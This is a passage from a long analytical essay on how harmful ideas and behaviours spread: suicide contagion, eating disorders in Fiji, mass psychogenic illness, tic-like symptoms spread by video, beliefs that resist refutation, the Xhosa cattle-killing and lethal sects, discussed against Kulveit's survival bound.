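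None of these studies was an experiment, but contagion is still the best explanation for at least part of the increase. Members of the public rarely know the celebrity, so the increase can't be the result of similar people becoming friends. A shared cause would have to coincide repeatedly with news of a celebrity's death. It would also have to explain Ha and Yang's finding that people reacted more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own gender.

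The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in 1897 that imitation had only minor, local effects and mostly hastened deaths that other causes would have produced. The recent studies do not settle this, because they followed suicide rates for at most two months and could have missed a later fall. But people often recover from a suicidal crisis, so someone whose death was hastened might otherwise have recovered.

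### Clusters and stories of recovery

Suicides sometimes occur in clusters, closer together in time and place than chance would predict, but these clusters account for a small share of all suicides. *Identifying Probable Suicide Clusters in Wales Using National Mortality Data* cites figures of 1.3 per cent in New Zealand and at least 2 per cent among American teenagers. *Spatial suicide clusters in Australia between 2010 and 2012* reports 5.6 per cent for young people and 2.3 per cent for adults. Even these percentages overstate how many suicides contagion could explain, since some of the deaths in each cluster would have occurred anyway.

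Most researchers compare suicide clusters to a contagious illness. The psychologist Thomas Joiner suggests instead that vulnerable people, like the distressed pupils in the example, had already come together because of what they had in common. The two accounts are compatible, because a death may do most harm to friends already at risk. *A Pilot Case-Control Study of the Social Media Activity* notes that few studies have examined how clusters start, so the case for contagion is weaker for clusters than for celebrity deaths.

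Stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis appear to have the opposite effect. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to end his life when three boys remind him of another way out. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined six randomised trials in which vulnerable people saw either such a story or something unrelated to suicide. Those who saw the story had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. The difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations, which means the average person in the story group had fewer suicidal thoughts than about 59 per cent of the comparison group.

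The trials followed people for at most four weeks and did not measure deaths. They also did not show that the stories made people more willing to seek help. But participants saw randomly assigned stories, so neither a shared cause nor the choice of friends can explain the result. The World Health Organization and others advise journalists not to glorify a suicide or report it repeatedly, and to explain that suicide is preventable and where people with suicidal thoughts can get help, such as from a doctor or a crisis line.

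### Television and eating disorders in Fiji

Eating disorders were once very rare in Fiji, where people traditionally admired sturdy bodies. *The rise of eating disorders in Asia* reports only one documented case before the mid-1990s. When broadcast television, including Western programmes, reached a rural area in 1995, the anthropologist and psychiatrist Anne Becker studied its effect on ethnic Fijian schoolgirls. She and her colleagues gave a questionnaire about attitudes to food and weight to 63 girls that year and to 65 girls three years later. Significantly more girls in the second group had scores that suggested disordered eating.

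Becker's two groups consisted of different girls, so the study cannot show that any individual changed. The groups were also small. If the true rate of high scores was one in five in both years, two samples of this size could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance. The increase was larger than chance would usually produce, but its true size is uncertain. A high score is also only a warning sign and does not establish that a girl had an eating disorder.

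Becker described the same three years as a time of rapid social and economic change, which could also have made girls anxious about their future and their appearance. Without a similar community that went through the same changes but had no television, nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to the programmes. *Media and Cultural Influences in African-American Girls' Eating Disorder Risk* still describes the Fijian research as the closest thing to evidence of a causal link between media and disordered eating.

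Later work suggests that girls may also be affected by what their friends watch. *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji* (Becker, 2011) found that girls whose friends had more media exposure were more likely to score in the top quarter on a questionnaire about eating problems (odds ratio 1.60, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.23). This remained true after adjusting for each girl's own exposure. Friends may pass on ideals of beauty, but girls who already worry about their weight may also become friends with each other. The evidence supports some influence from media and friends, though it doesn't show that television alone brought eating disorders to Fiji.

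### Real symptoms without infection or poison

In mass psychogenic illness, symptoms spread quickly through a group although doctors can find no infection, poison or injury to explain them. The people affected are not pretending. A frightened person may breathe too fast, which lowers carbon dioxide in the blood and causes dizziness, tingling and faintness. People watching for signs of poisoning also notice minor discomforts they would usually ignore, become more afraid and feel worse. According to *Mass Psychogenic Illness*, outbreaks often start with a bad smell, a sound or a suspicious-looking substance.

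*Outbreak of Mass Sociogenic Illness in a School Feeding Program* describes an outbreak in north-west Bangladesh in 2010. A girl noticed that the label on a packet of biscuits from a school feeding programme was darker than usual, and took this as the work of a demon and a sign that the biscuits were poisonous. She fell ill, and so did other pupils who saw her. Someone then phoned a pupil at another school, and a rumour that children had died after eating the biscuits spread to nearby primary schools, where more children developed symptoms.

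Contaminated biscuits could have made the children ill without any spread between them, so investigators had to rule them out. Laboratory results and conditions at the schools did not fit contamination. The diagnosis of psychogenic illness could still be wrong, since it relies partly on finding no other cause, but fear explains better than poison why the children recovered quickly and why symptoms spread along with the news.

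### Tic-like symptoms and online videos

From spring 2019, specialists in several countries began to see young people who had suddenly developed movements and outbursts resembling the tics of Tourette syndrome. Tourette syndrome usually begins gradually at age five or six, while most of these patients were teenagers or young adults. Doctors diagnosed a functional neurological disorder, in which people have real, involuntary symptoms that damage to the nervous system doesn't explain. Müller-Vahl and Edwards (2021), in *Mind the Difference Between Primary Tics and Functional Tic-like Behaviors*, note that researchers have linked the cases to popular videos of tic-like behaviour and to the stress of the COVID-19 pandemic.

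*Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2022) examined 32 such patients at a clinic in Hanover. All had watched the same German YouTube channel, whose host shows his life with Tourette syndrome. This alone proves little, because the study included only patients who had developed symptoms after seeing such videos, and the channel had gained a million subscribers in less than three months.

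The details of the symptoms are more convincing. Patients made many of the same movements as the host and shouted many of the same words, including "Pommes" (French fries). Seventeen had given their condition an old-fashioned German first name, as he had. Half of the patients were male, whereas about nine in ten patients in studies from Canada, Britain and the United States were female. Fremer and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the best-known German host was a man and the best-known English-language host was a woman.

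The pandemic cannot have started the German outbreak, since 19 of the 32 patients had developed symptoms before COVID-19 reached the country. It may have made the problem worse later. In England, more than four times as many teenage girls developed tic-like symptoms during the pandemic as before it, according to *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* (Cavanna, Spini and colleagues, 2024).

Videos probably don't explain every case. In the largest group that Cavanna and colleagues reviewed, 294 patients from ten specialist clinics, almost 60 per cent reported having seen tic-related content online. Some of the others may have forgotten seeing it or picked up the symptoms from people they knew. All eight girls in one school outbreak had seen tics in person, but only three had seen them on social media. Most patients in the follow-up studies improved. At a Boston hospital, 79 per cent of 56 patients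 improved, whatever treatment they had received.

### Whether culture only gives distress a form

Some researchers think the distress behind these illnesses has other causes, and culture shows people how to express it. Nearly all the patients in Hanover had other psychiatric symptoms, and almost half had experienced bullying. *A case report of mass conversion disorder* describes a similar pattern at a school in eastern Nepal, where girls under heavy academic pressure fell ill while stories circulated about a girl said to have been murdered nearby. On this view, a ghost story or a video determines which symptoms people develop, and without it they might have become ill in some other way.

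If that is right, a new kind of symptom should partly replace older ones, and many kinds should become more common when life gets more stressful. The second prediction has some support. Cavanna and colleagues cite American specialists who diagnosed 60 per cent more new patients with functional movement disorders of all kinds in the first eight months of the pandemic. Only 4 of the 45 new patients had tic-like symptoms. But these figures do not show whether the patients who developed tics would otherwise have had different symptoms or none.

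The form that distress takes can also do harm itself. Twenty of the Hanover patients had taken tic drugs, which do not work for functional symptoms. Nineteen had gained privileges such as permission to leave the classroom whenever they wanted, which Fremer and colleagues think helped to keep the symptoms going. In Fiji, social change may have made girls anxious, but an ideal of thinness could have turned that anxiety towards food. The form matters most for suicide, because news of one can cause more deaths even if it affects only people already in despair.

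### Why selection hardly removes these patterns

These harms affect too few people for competition between communities to have much effect on which customs survive. Australia had 3,139 suicides in 2020, or about 240 every four weeks. A 13 per cent rise lasting four weeks would mean about 31 more deaths, each a terrible loss to those left behind. But a country of more than 25 million people would be no less able to compete with its neighbours, so its customs for reporting the news would be just as likely to survive.

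The survival bound also assumes that an idea needs the people it harms in order to spread. Journalists, and readers who come to no harm themselves, spread news of a celebrity's death to millions of people. By December 2021, the German channel's videos had about 316 million views, presumably nearly all from people who never developed a tic. A feed that ranks videos by engagement can keep recommending them as long as healthy viewers watch.

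People can still change these patterns deliberately. Journalists, for example, can follow the guidelines on reporting suicide without waiting for a community to fail. But journalists in several countries have resisted the guidelines, arguing that the evidence of harm is too weak to justify changing how they report.

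## How belief systems resist refutation

Some beliefs come with ready explanations for contrary evidence, so believers can hear it, think about it and carry on as before. Kulveit and colleagues count criticism among the ways people can steer their culture, and an informational cascade should end once people learn that they have chosen badly, but both ideas depend on people giving up a harmful belief when they meet good evidence against it.

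### Devices that protect a belief

Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, describes five devices of this kind, drawing on joint work with the philosopher Johan Braeckman.

| Device | Example |
|---|---|
| Vague or shifting claims | When Christ did not visibly return in 1873–74, the movement that became the Jehovah's Witnesses concluded that he had come as an invisible spirit |
| Invisible causes that people infer only from results | A water diviner left his failures out of his score because his powers had not been working at the time |
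| Explanations of why critics disagree | Sigmund Freud attributed objections to psychoanalysis to the critics' own repressed wishes |
| Rules against testing | Some homeopaths say that every patient is unique, which would make it pointless to compare groups of patients |
| Escape clauses | Some parapsychologists say that sceptical observers disrupt psychic powers |

Believers who use these devices pay attention to the evidence. Boudry cites a study in which people who bet on sport remembered their losses better than their wins, because they had gone over the losses looking for reasons why they had nearly won. People like to think of themselves as fair-minded, so they want an excuse that would convince a fair-minded person, and clever people are good at finding one.

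Nobody has to plan these defences. When a prediction fails, members of a group may try out several explanations, and the most satisfying one catches on. Boudry argues that groups without a good explanation tend to break up, so the groups that last usually have well-defended beliefs. This is plausible, but he mostly describes the beliefs that lasted and does not compare them with those that died out. The same is true of his later work with Hofhuis on witch-hunting.

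### The Azande poison oracle

*Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, is the classic account of a protected belief, based on fieldwork in southern Sudan. To find out whether a neighbour had bewitched a sick relative, for example, Azande men gave poison to a chicken and asked the oracle to kill it if the answer was yes. They then poisoned a second chicken and reversed the question, so that survival meant yes. The verdict counted only if the two answers agreed.

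Even if the poison killed half of all chickens at random, the two answers in this check would agree in half of all consultations. When the answers disagreed, the Azande had many possible explanations: someone had gathered the wrong plant or broken a taboo, the poison was too old, or a witch had interfered. They also threw out poison that killed every chicken or none, which would never have given a consistent verdict.

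Experience could seldom contradict a consistent verdict from the oracle, since nobody could independently check whether a neighbour was a witch. Evans-Pritchard called Azande explanations for the oracle's failures "secondary elaborations". He thought the Azande reasoned very well within their beliefs but had no other ideas from which to question them. While he lived among them, he ran his own household by consulting the oracle and found this as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

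We cannot judge how much harm the oracle did from its resistance to refutation. In Evans-Pritchard's time, a man it named as a witch usually had only to blow water over a chicken's wing and declare his goodwill. Earlier, a dead person's relatives might kill the man the oracle blamed for the death.

### When it is reasonable to blame something else

A person can protect a belief in this way without reasoning badly. Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief, shows why. Suppose an Azande man is 90 per cent sure that the oracle knows the truth. He also relies on a helper assumption, that this batch of poison is good, and is 60 per cent sure of that. He treats the two as independent. If the oracle knows the truth and the poison is good, the oracle cannot contradict itself. If it knows the truth but the poison is bad, it certainly will. If it does not know the truth,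 a contradiction is 50 per cent likely.

| Theory | Helper | Probability beforehand | Chance of a contradiction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.41. After a contradiction, the probability that the theory is true is 0.36/0.41, or 0.88, and the probability that the poison is good is 0.03/0.41, or 0.07. The man should throw out the poison and go on trusting the oracle almost as much as before. If he had been 95 per cent sure of the poison, a single contradiction would have cut his confidence in the oracle to 47 per cent.

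His confidence should still fall over time, but very slowly. If he starts each consultation with a new batch that he is 60 per cent sure of, a contradiction multiplies the odds in the oracle's favour by 0.8 and a consistent verdict multiplies them by 1.2. If half the verdicts are contradictory, his confidence takes more than a hundred consultations to fall below 50 per cent. If he learns from experience to expect half of all batches to be bad, contradictions are exactly as common as his theory predicts, so no number of them will change his mind.

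*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses this kind of analysis to explain why people hold on to many beliefs, from stereotypes to conspiracy theories. When a prediction fails, people mainly blame whichever assumption was weaker to begin with. Scientists reason the same way. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, which astronomers then found. Le Verrier later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and he died believing in it, but it does not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

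Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way both times, so an outsider could not have told the good excuse from the bad one by its form. Astronomers could tell them apart by looking for the planets. The Azande had no comparable way to find out whether a witch had spoiled the poison.

Gershman argues only that stubbornness by itself does not prove people irrational. His account works best if people expect events to have a few reliable causes, and he cites experiments in which even four-year-olds explained an unreliable machine by a hidden cause instead of by chance. He leaves open how much wishful thinking also contributes. The analysis also takes the man's initial 90 per cent for granted, though he probably got it from his elders and not from testing the oracle. Gershman advises working on the helper assumptions before attacking the main belief. To persuade the man, someone could begin by getting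 him to agree, before any chicken was poisoned, on what would count as good poison.

### Echo chambers

In many groups, the most important helper assumption is about whom to trust. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members have not heard the other side, from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust it. Hearing the missing information may be enough to end a bubble. Members of an echo chamber may hear outside views every day, but their leaders have told them in advance that outsiders are dishonest or malicious.

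Criticism can then strengthen the belief it targets. Boudry quotes L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, telling followers that everyone who attacked the movement had crimes to hide. Suppose a member is 70 per cent sure that a leader who gives such a warning is right. The member thinks outsiders are certain to attack if the leader is right, but only 50 per cent likely to if the leader is wrong. An attack should then raise the member's confidence to 82 per cent (0.70/0.85). The 50 per cent estimate is the weak point, because outsiders would probably be just as ready to attack a leader who was wrong. If so, the attack is no evidence either way.

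Nguyen does not think members of echo chambers are necessarily lazy or stupid. Everyone relies on other people for most of what they know, and someone who grew up trusting the wrong people may reason carefully from what those people say. Governments and companies do sometimes lie and hide the evidence, so distrust of outsiders can be justified, and a belief protected by that distrust may be true.

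If distrust is the problem, more facts from a distrusted source will do little good. Nguyen's example of escape is Derek Black, who grew up as a rising figure in the American white nationalist movement and left it after repeated invitations to Friday dinners from a Jewish fellow student. The story suggests that personal trust has to come before argument, but one case cannot show how often this works.

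### Believers after a failed prophecy

The most famous evidence that people cling to refuted beliefs comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that beings from space had told her a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences. In their account, when neither saucers nor flood came, Martin received a message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity then tried to spread their beliefs. Festinger argued that they felt cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, and relieved it by seeking others who agreed with them.

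*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to dispute nearly all of this. The group had sought converts for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had published the prophecy in a magazine, and the researchers' own notes describe members working hard to persuade visiting teenagers that they were among the saved.

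The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

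The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly concludes that members stopped believing in it and that the psychologists knowingly misrepresented the case. But he acknowledges that members kept believing for some days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted.

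Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs deepened after the prediction failed, and that the study's flaws damage the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly suggests. Kelly replies, in effect, that the flood prediction never tested their belief in aliens. The two positions are compatible. In Gershman's terms, Martin gave up a helper assumption about the date and kept the central belief that beings from space were speaking to her.

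The Millerites, whom Festinger and his colleagues used as a historical comparison, followed both paths. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, convinced perhaps 50,000 Americans that Christ would soon return, and many of them came to expect him on 22 October 1844. When the day passed, most drifted away. A small number decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it. Their movement became the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which had about 3,500 members when it was founded in 1863 and now has more than 20 million.

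A failed prophecy seems to badly weaken most religious groups, but the few that find a durable explanation can grow very large. Kelly argues in a separate article that researchers have often wrongly concluded from groups like the Adventists that failure strengthens faith, because groups that survive are easier to find. Of five groups that the religion scholar J. Gordon Melton cited as survivors, Kelly says, two broke up at once, one lost many of its members and one cannot be traced. Other researchers who watched groups through a failed prophecy generally found less conviction or less recruiting afterwards. In some other cases, [believers acted on a prophecy and died as a result](#) before they could reconsider.

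### How far evidence changes people's minds

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles and found that conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. The tendency of a correction to strengthen a false belief became known as the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for it on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found no reliable sign of it. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side.

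Nyhan has since argued that false beliefs last for other reasons. The effect of a correction often fades, and politicians and the media keep repeating the original claim. People may also accept a correction without changing anything that depends on it. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood found that fact-checks of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign claims made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but did not lower their opinion of him.

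Conspiracy theories should be a harder test, because believers can dismiss contrary evidence as part of the plot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence they had given. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Belief hardly changed in a comparison group that discussed an unrelated subject. About a quarter of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

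These results fit Gershman's advice, since the model could answer each person's supporting reasons one by one. In a follow-up, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts. But in a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues of people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, a model arguing for the theory changed their beliefs about as much as one arguing against it.

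Most participants in the 2024 experiment still believed their theory to some degree afterwards, and all of them had agreed to discuss it. They could also change their minds in private without losing much. Laughead had lost his job for promoting Martin's prophecy, and newspapers were mocking him. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken pretended to be losing faith and asked Laughead what he thought. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt."

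## Prophecies that destroyed their believers, and how harmful an idea can become

Laughead lost his job over a failed prophecy, but a prophecy can do much more harm than that. In 1856 and 1857, most of the Xhosa, a cattle-keeping people in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, killed their herds and destroyed their grain because a teenage girl said that the dead would then rise and bring better cattle. About 40,000 people starved. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit uses the disaster as the main example of the survival bound, since nobody today seems to believe the prophecy.

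### The Xhosa cattle-killing

By 1856 the Xhosa had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years, and Britain had annexed about half their territory. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) describes how British troops burned crops and seized cattle in the war of 1850–53, leaving many families without a calf or a bag of seed corn. Sir George Grey, who became governor of the Cape Colony in late 1854, then began placing British magistrates over the chiefs.

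Lungsickness, a bacterial disease of cattle, reached the Cape in 1853 on a ship carrying European bulls. *Cattle and colonialism* (Glover, 2021) reports that infected animals could look healthy for up to eight weeks, so quarantine often failed. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) estimates that the disease killed more than 100,000 Xhosa cattle. A chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500. The Xhosa usually attributed disasters on this scale to witchcraft, which in their view included sexual and other wrongdoing. In 1855 at least five prophets told people to kill their cattle and stop planting. They said the Russians, then fighting Britain in the Crimea, were dead Xhosa warriors on their way to help.

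In April 1856 Nongqawuse, who was about 16, said that two long-dead men had spoken to her by a river. By her account, they promised that the whole nation would rise from the dead if people gave up witchcraft, stopped planting and killed all their cattle, which "defiled hands" had reared. People were also to dig new grain pits and build new cattle enclosures for the abundance that would follow. Her uncle Mhlakaza took the message to the chiefs.

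The Xhosa king, Sarhili, visited the place in July and ordered his people to obey. Among the other chiefs, Phatho and Mhala believed, Sandile wavered, and Kama and Anta refused. But a chief who refused could not always stop his people from obeying, and most of Kama's followers deserted him for a nephew who supported the prophecy.

The dead did not appear on 16 August 1856, the first date set. Sarhili blamed people for selling their cattle instead of sacrificing them. More dates passed, the last in May 1857, and each time the prophets blamed those who had kept their herds. Believers thought the dead would not rise until the last beast was killed, so they saw every unbeliever as holding back the whole nation, and some threatened their own relatives with spears. One of Sarhili's councillors, Gxabagxaba, gave up his large herds out of loyalty, though he said he did not believe, and soon lost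 his mind. The number of cattle killed therefore overstates how many people believed the prophecy.

Peires estimates that about 85 per cent of Xhosa men took part and that they killed 400,000 cattle. He inferred the first figure from how few men remained in seven chiefdoms at the end of 1857, assuming that nearly all the men who had died or left were believers.

Grey used the famine to complete the conquest. South African History Online describes how he suppressed a charitable relief committee and had officials give rations only to people who agreed to work for colonists. By the end of 1857, 29,142 Xhosa had registered for labour in the colony. Courts convicted several chiefs on thin evidence. Phatho, for example, was convicted of possessing stolen horses. Grey's forces drove out Sarhili, who had been asking for aid. The colony gave most of the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and African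 allies. Grey said the colony could draw "very great permanent advantages" from what had happened.

### How far the prophecy was the cause

Grey claimed that the chiefs had ordered the cattle-killing so that hungry people would go to war. The Xhosa historian William Gqoba, who witnessed the events and later interviewed believers, replied that people planning a war would have killed only oxen and would have prepared shields and weapons. Many Xhosa have long believed instead that Grey himself was behind the prophecy. Peires rejects both theories, but *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (Kros, 2022) reports that he still lays most of the blame on Grey and the colonists, for making people desperate and then exploiting their hunger.

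Peires considers lungsickness a necessary cause of the cattle-killing. The disease never reached Anta's herds in the mountains, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that refused entirely to take part. Chief Feni opposed the killing for almost a year, but he began slaughtering in April 1857 when his own cattle fell ill, although the prophecy had already failed several times. But the disease alone was not enough. The Mfengu, allies of the colony who lived among and alongside the Xhosa, reported losing at least 90 per cent of their cattle, and almost all of them ignored Nongqawuse.

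Later research has weakened the link between lungsickness and the cattle-killing. *Nongqawuse's Prophecies Revisited* (Slingers, 2022) cites the historian Chris Andreas, who found that the disease broke out among the Xhosa more than a year before the mass killing, that it ruined some households and spared others, and that colonial estimates of the losses are unreliable. The delay is less of a problem for Peires than it seems, because prophets in 1855 were already calling for slaughter in the districts the disease had hit first. Slingers also points out that Gqoba's informants gave lungsickness little importance and blamed *ubuthi*, the poison of witchcraft. He argues that historians have wrongly treated religion as a side effect of material hardship, and that the prophecy convinced people because it drew on their existing beliefs about their ancestors, sacrifice and the creation of the world.

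Other critics dispute who shaped the message. Helen Bradford objects that historians have made Nongqawuse the mouthpiece of her uncle, Mhlakaza, although she condemned adultery and incest and told people to stop cultivating, which was women's work. Women supported the movement in large numbers. Peires had identified Mhlakaza with Wilhelm Goliath, a Christian convert and former servant of an archdeacon, which would explain why the prophecy resembled Christian teaching about the resurrection. Davies (2007) says in *Raising the dead* that the evidence disproves this identification. The prophecy could have resembled Christian teaching even if they were different men, because the prophet Nxele had combined Christian and Xhosa beliefs some forty years earlier.

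The most radical challenge comes from *Rectifying the ‘false’ colonial narrative of Nongqawuse and the cattle culling*, a 2025 newspaper article by the South African writer JJ Klaas. Klaas argues that the Xhosa killed their cattle to stop an epidemic, that the British had introduced the disease as a weapon, and that colonists made up the story of the prophecy to hide this. But Andreas describes the arrival of the disease as accidental, and it came more than a year before Grey did. A cull also wouldn't explain why people destroyed their grain and left their fields unplanted. Still, Klaas has good reason to distrust how others have used the story. Kros recalls that schools under apartheid taught it as evidence that black people left to themselves were gullible.

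Mphuthumi Ntabeni takes a middle position in the Daily Dispatch (2026), arguing that killing sick and exposed cattle was a sensible way to contain the disease, but that extending the slaughter to every animal was a mistake. This view fits the evidence best. War and disease explain why people were desperate and why slaughter seemed reasonable, while the prophecy explains why they also gave up healthy cattle, grain and a year's planting. Grey's policies then made the famine deadlier. The prophecy was a real cause of the disaster, though it might have found few followers in a secure and well-fed country.

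### The comparison with deadly diseases

Kulveit compares harmful ideas to germs. Ebola kills so many of its victims so quickly that it spreads poorly, whereas COVID-19 spread around the world partly because most people survived it. An idea that kills its carriers likewise loses the people who would have passed it on.

Suppose each carrier of a mild belief wins two converts a year and stays active for ten years on average. A more extreme version is twice as persuasive, perhaps because its followers' sacrifices impress people, but its carriers stay active for only two and a half years.

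| | Mild version | Deadly version |
|---|---|---|
| Converts per carrier per year | 2 | 4 |
| Average years active | 10 | 2.5 |
| Converts per carrier in total | 20 | 10 |
| Carriers after one year, starting from one | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carriers after two years | about 45 | about 1,340 |

In the first three rows, the deadly version wins half as many converts per carrier, which is Kulveit's point. But in the last two it spreads much faster, so that point may not be very reassuring. Those two rows assume that carriers face the same risk of dying at any time and that new people are easy to find, so the deadly version's carriers are replaced before their deaths matter. The mild version has the advantage only when potential converts become scarce. It can keep growing until fewer than one in 20 of the people its carriers approach are still open to it, while the deadly version starts to shrink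 at one in ten.

The comparison also assumes that an idea becomes more persuasive only by becoming more dangerous. A germ that multiplies faster in the body tends to make the patient both more infectious and more ill, but a preacher can become more persuasive without shortening anyone's life, and a deadly doctrine can be unpersuasive.

Xhosa history gives the comparison some support. Nxele, who prophesied between 1816 and 1819, told people to kill their red cattle, and Mlanjeni, the prophet of the 1850–53 war, told them to kill the yellow and dun ones. These partial demands left most herds alive, and similar prophecies kept appearing. Nongqawuse's demand that they kill every animal ruined her followers in 13 months, and the Xhosa never again killed their cattle on that scale.

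But the prophecy died out because its believers gave it up when it failed, not because they died. Most of them lived to see the last date pass. Slingers quotes Bradford's figure of 200,000 people swayed by the movement, which would mean that about one in five died. Nongqawuse herself survived, and a British magistrate questioned her in April 1858.

A reader of Kulveit's essay objected that the Xhosa are an odd warning of extinction, since they now number more than nine million. Kulveit had written only that the community disintegrated, and its loss of land and independence was permanent enough to justify the word. Still, the recovery of the Xhosa population shows that people can abandon a ruinous idea and survive it. The survival bound is therefore only the last of several limits on a harmful belief. The Xhosa stopped killing their cattle before reaching it, because the prophecy had failed.

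The belief did not vanish completely. Peires found that the wider expectation of a redeemer and a final upheaval remained strong well into the twentieth century. In 1912 the Xhosa writer S. E. K. Mqhayi argued that events had proved Nongqawuse right. He reasoned that she had promised grain, and a man who had not ploughed for ten years could now fill his sacks with imported maize.

### Lethal sects and the Taiping war

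In small, closed groups, an idea can come much closer to killing everyone who holds it. At Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana run by the American preacher Jim Jones, more than 900 members of his Peoples Temple died in November 1978, most of them by poison. About a third were children, whom adults poisoned first. Armed guards surrounded the gathering. Many of the dead were murdered, so the death toll does not measure how many people were willing to die for what Jones taught.

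The same caution applies to Shakahola, a forest in Kenya where investigators began to uncover mass graves in 2023 and eventually exhumed more than 400 bodies. Prosecutors say that the preacher Paul Mackenzie told his followers to starve themselves in order to meet Jesus. Most of the dead had starved, but pathologists found that others, including children, had been strangled, suffocated or beaten. In early 2024 prosecutors charged Mackenzie and others with manslaughter and terrorism, and with murdering 191 children. They pleaded not guilty.

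Jones's movement collapsed after the deaths, as Kulveit's argument predicts. Its collapse didn't protect the people at Shakahola 45 years later, who followed a different preacher and doctrine. The survival bound can remove a particular deadly belief without changing whatever makes people willing to follow the next one.

The Taiping war in China caused far more deaths, but the movement behind it survived for years. After repeatedly failing the civil service examinations, Hong Xiuquan concluded, partly from a Christian tract, that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers rose against the Qing dynasty around 1850, captured Nanjing in 1853 and held it for 11 years. Historians commonly estimate that at least 20 million people died, most of them from hunger and disease. Many of the dead had never accepted Hong's teaching, and Qing armies did much of the killing. Many believers died too,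 but for years the movement could replace them with recruits and conscripts.

### Where the survival bound gives little protection

Kulveit acknowledges that the worst lasting ideologies have tended to harm outsiders. In the example above, each carrier of an idea that shortened only other people's lives would still make 20 converts. The beliefs that guided Grey spread among British officials and settlers, and could do so whether or not any Xhosa survived. The same reader objected that, on this reasoning, the world's ideas should have evolved to be as bad for the Xhosa as possible. Another reader correctly answered that such ideas gain nothing from harming the Xhosa and can simply spread regardless of what happens to them. That is dangerous enough when the people who hold an idea want someone else's land, and Kulveit fears that ideas carried by AI could come to spread regardless of what happens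 to anyone.

The bound also doesn't limit how miserable a belief can make its followers. A belief that kept them poor, frightened or in pain for the full ten years would still win 20 converts per carrier if they were equally keen to spread it.

Writing also weakens the bound, because a text can outlast everyone who believed it. Hong took his central idea from a printed tract and needed no Christian community to build a movement on it. Written records can also help people avoid a disaster. Gqoba's interviews preserve both what Nongqawuse promised and what followed, so readers are more likely to take them as a warning than to believe the prophecy.

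Where the limit on how harmful an idea can become does apply, it takes effect only after people have been harmed. The Xhosa who stopped believing the prophecy in February 1857 had already killed their cattle and missed the spring planting.

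## Printing, radio and social media as spreaders of harm

Hong Xiuquan could take his central idea from a printed tract because print carries ideas to people far from anyone who lives by them. Radio and social media do the same. These media may only spread every idea faster, or they may also change which ideas prevail.

Faster spread can do damage by itself, because more people take up a harmful idea before anyone can warn them. Suppose the harm takes five years to show. If the number of people who hold the idea doubles every year, one person becomes 32 by then. If it doubles every three months, one becomes about a million. But a faster medium also spreads warnings and useful knowledge faster. To show that a medium changed which ideas spread most, we need evidence that it gave some ideas an advantage over their rivals.

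### Witch-hunting manuals

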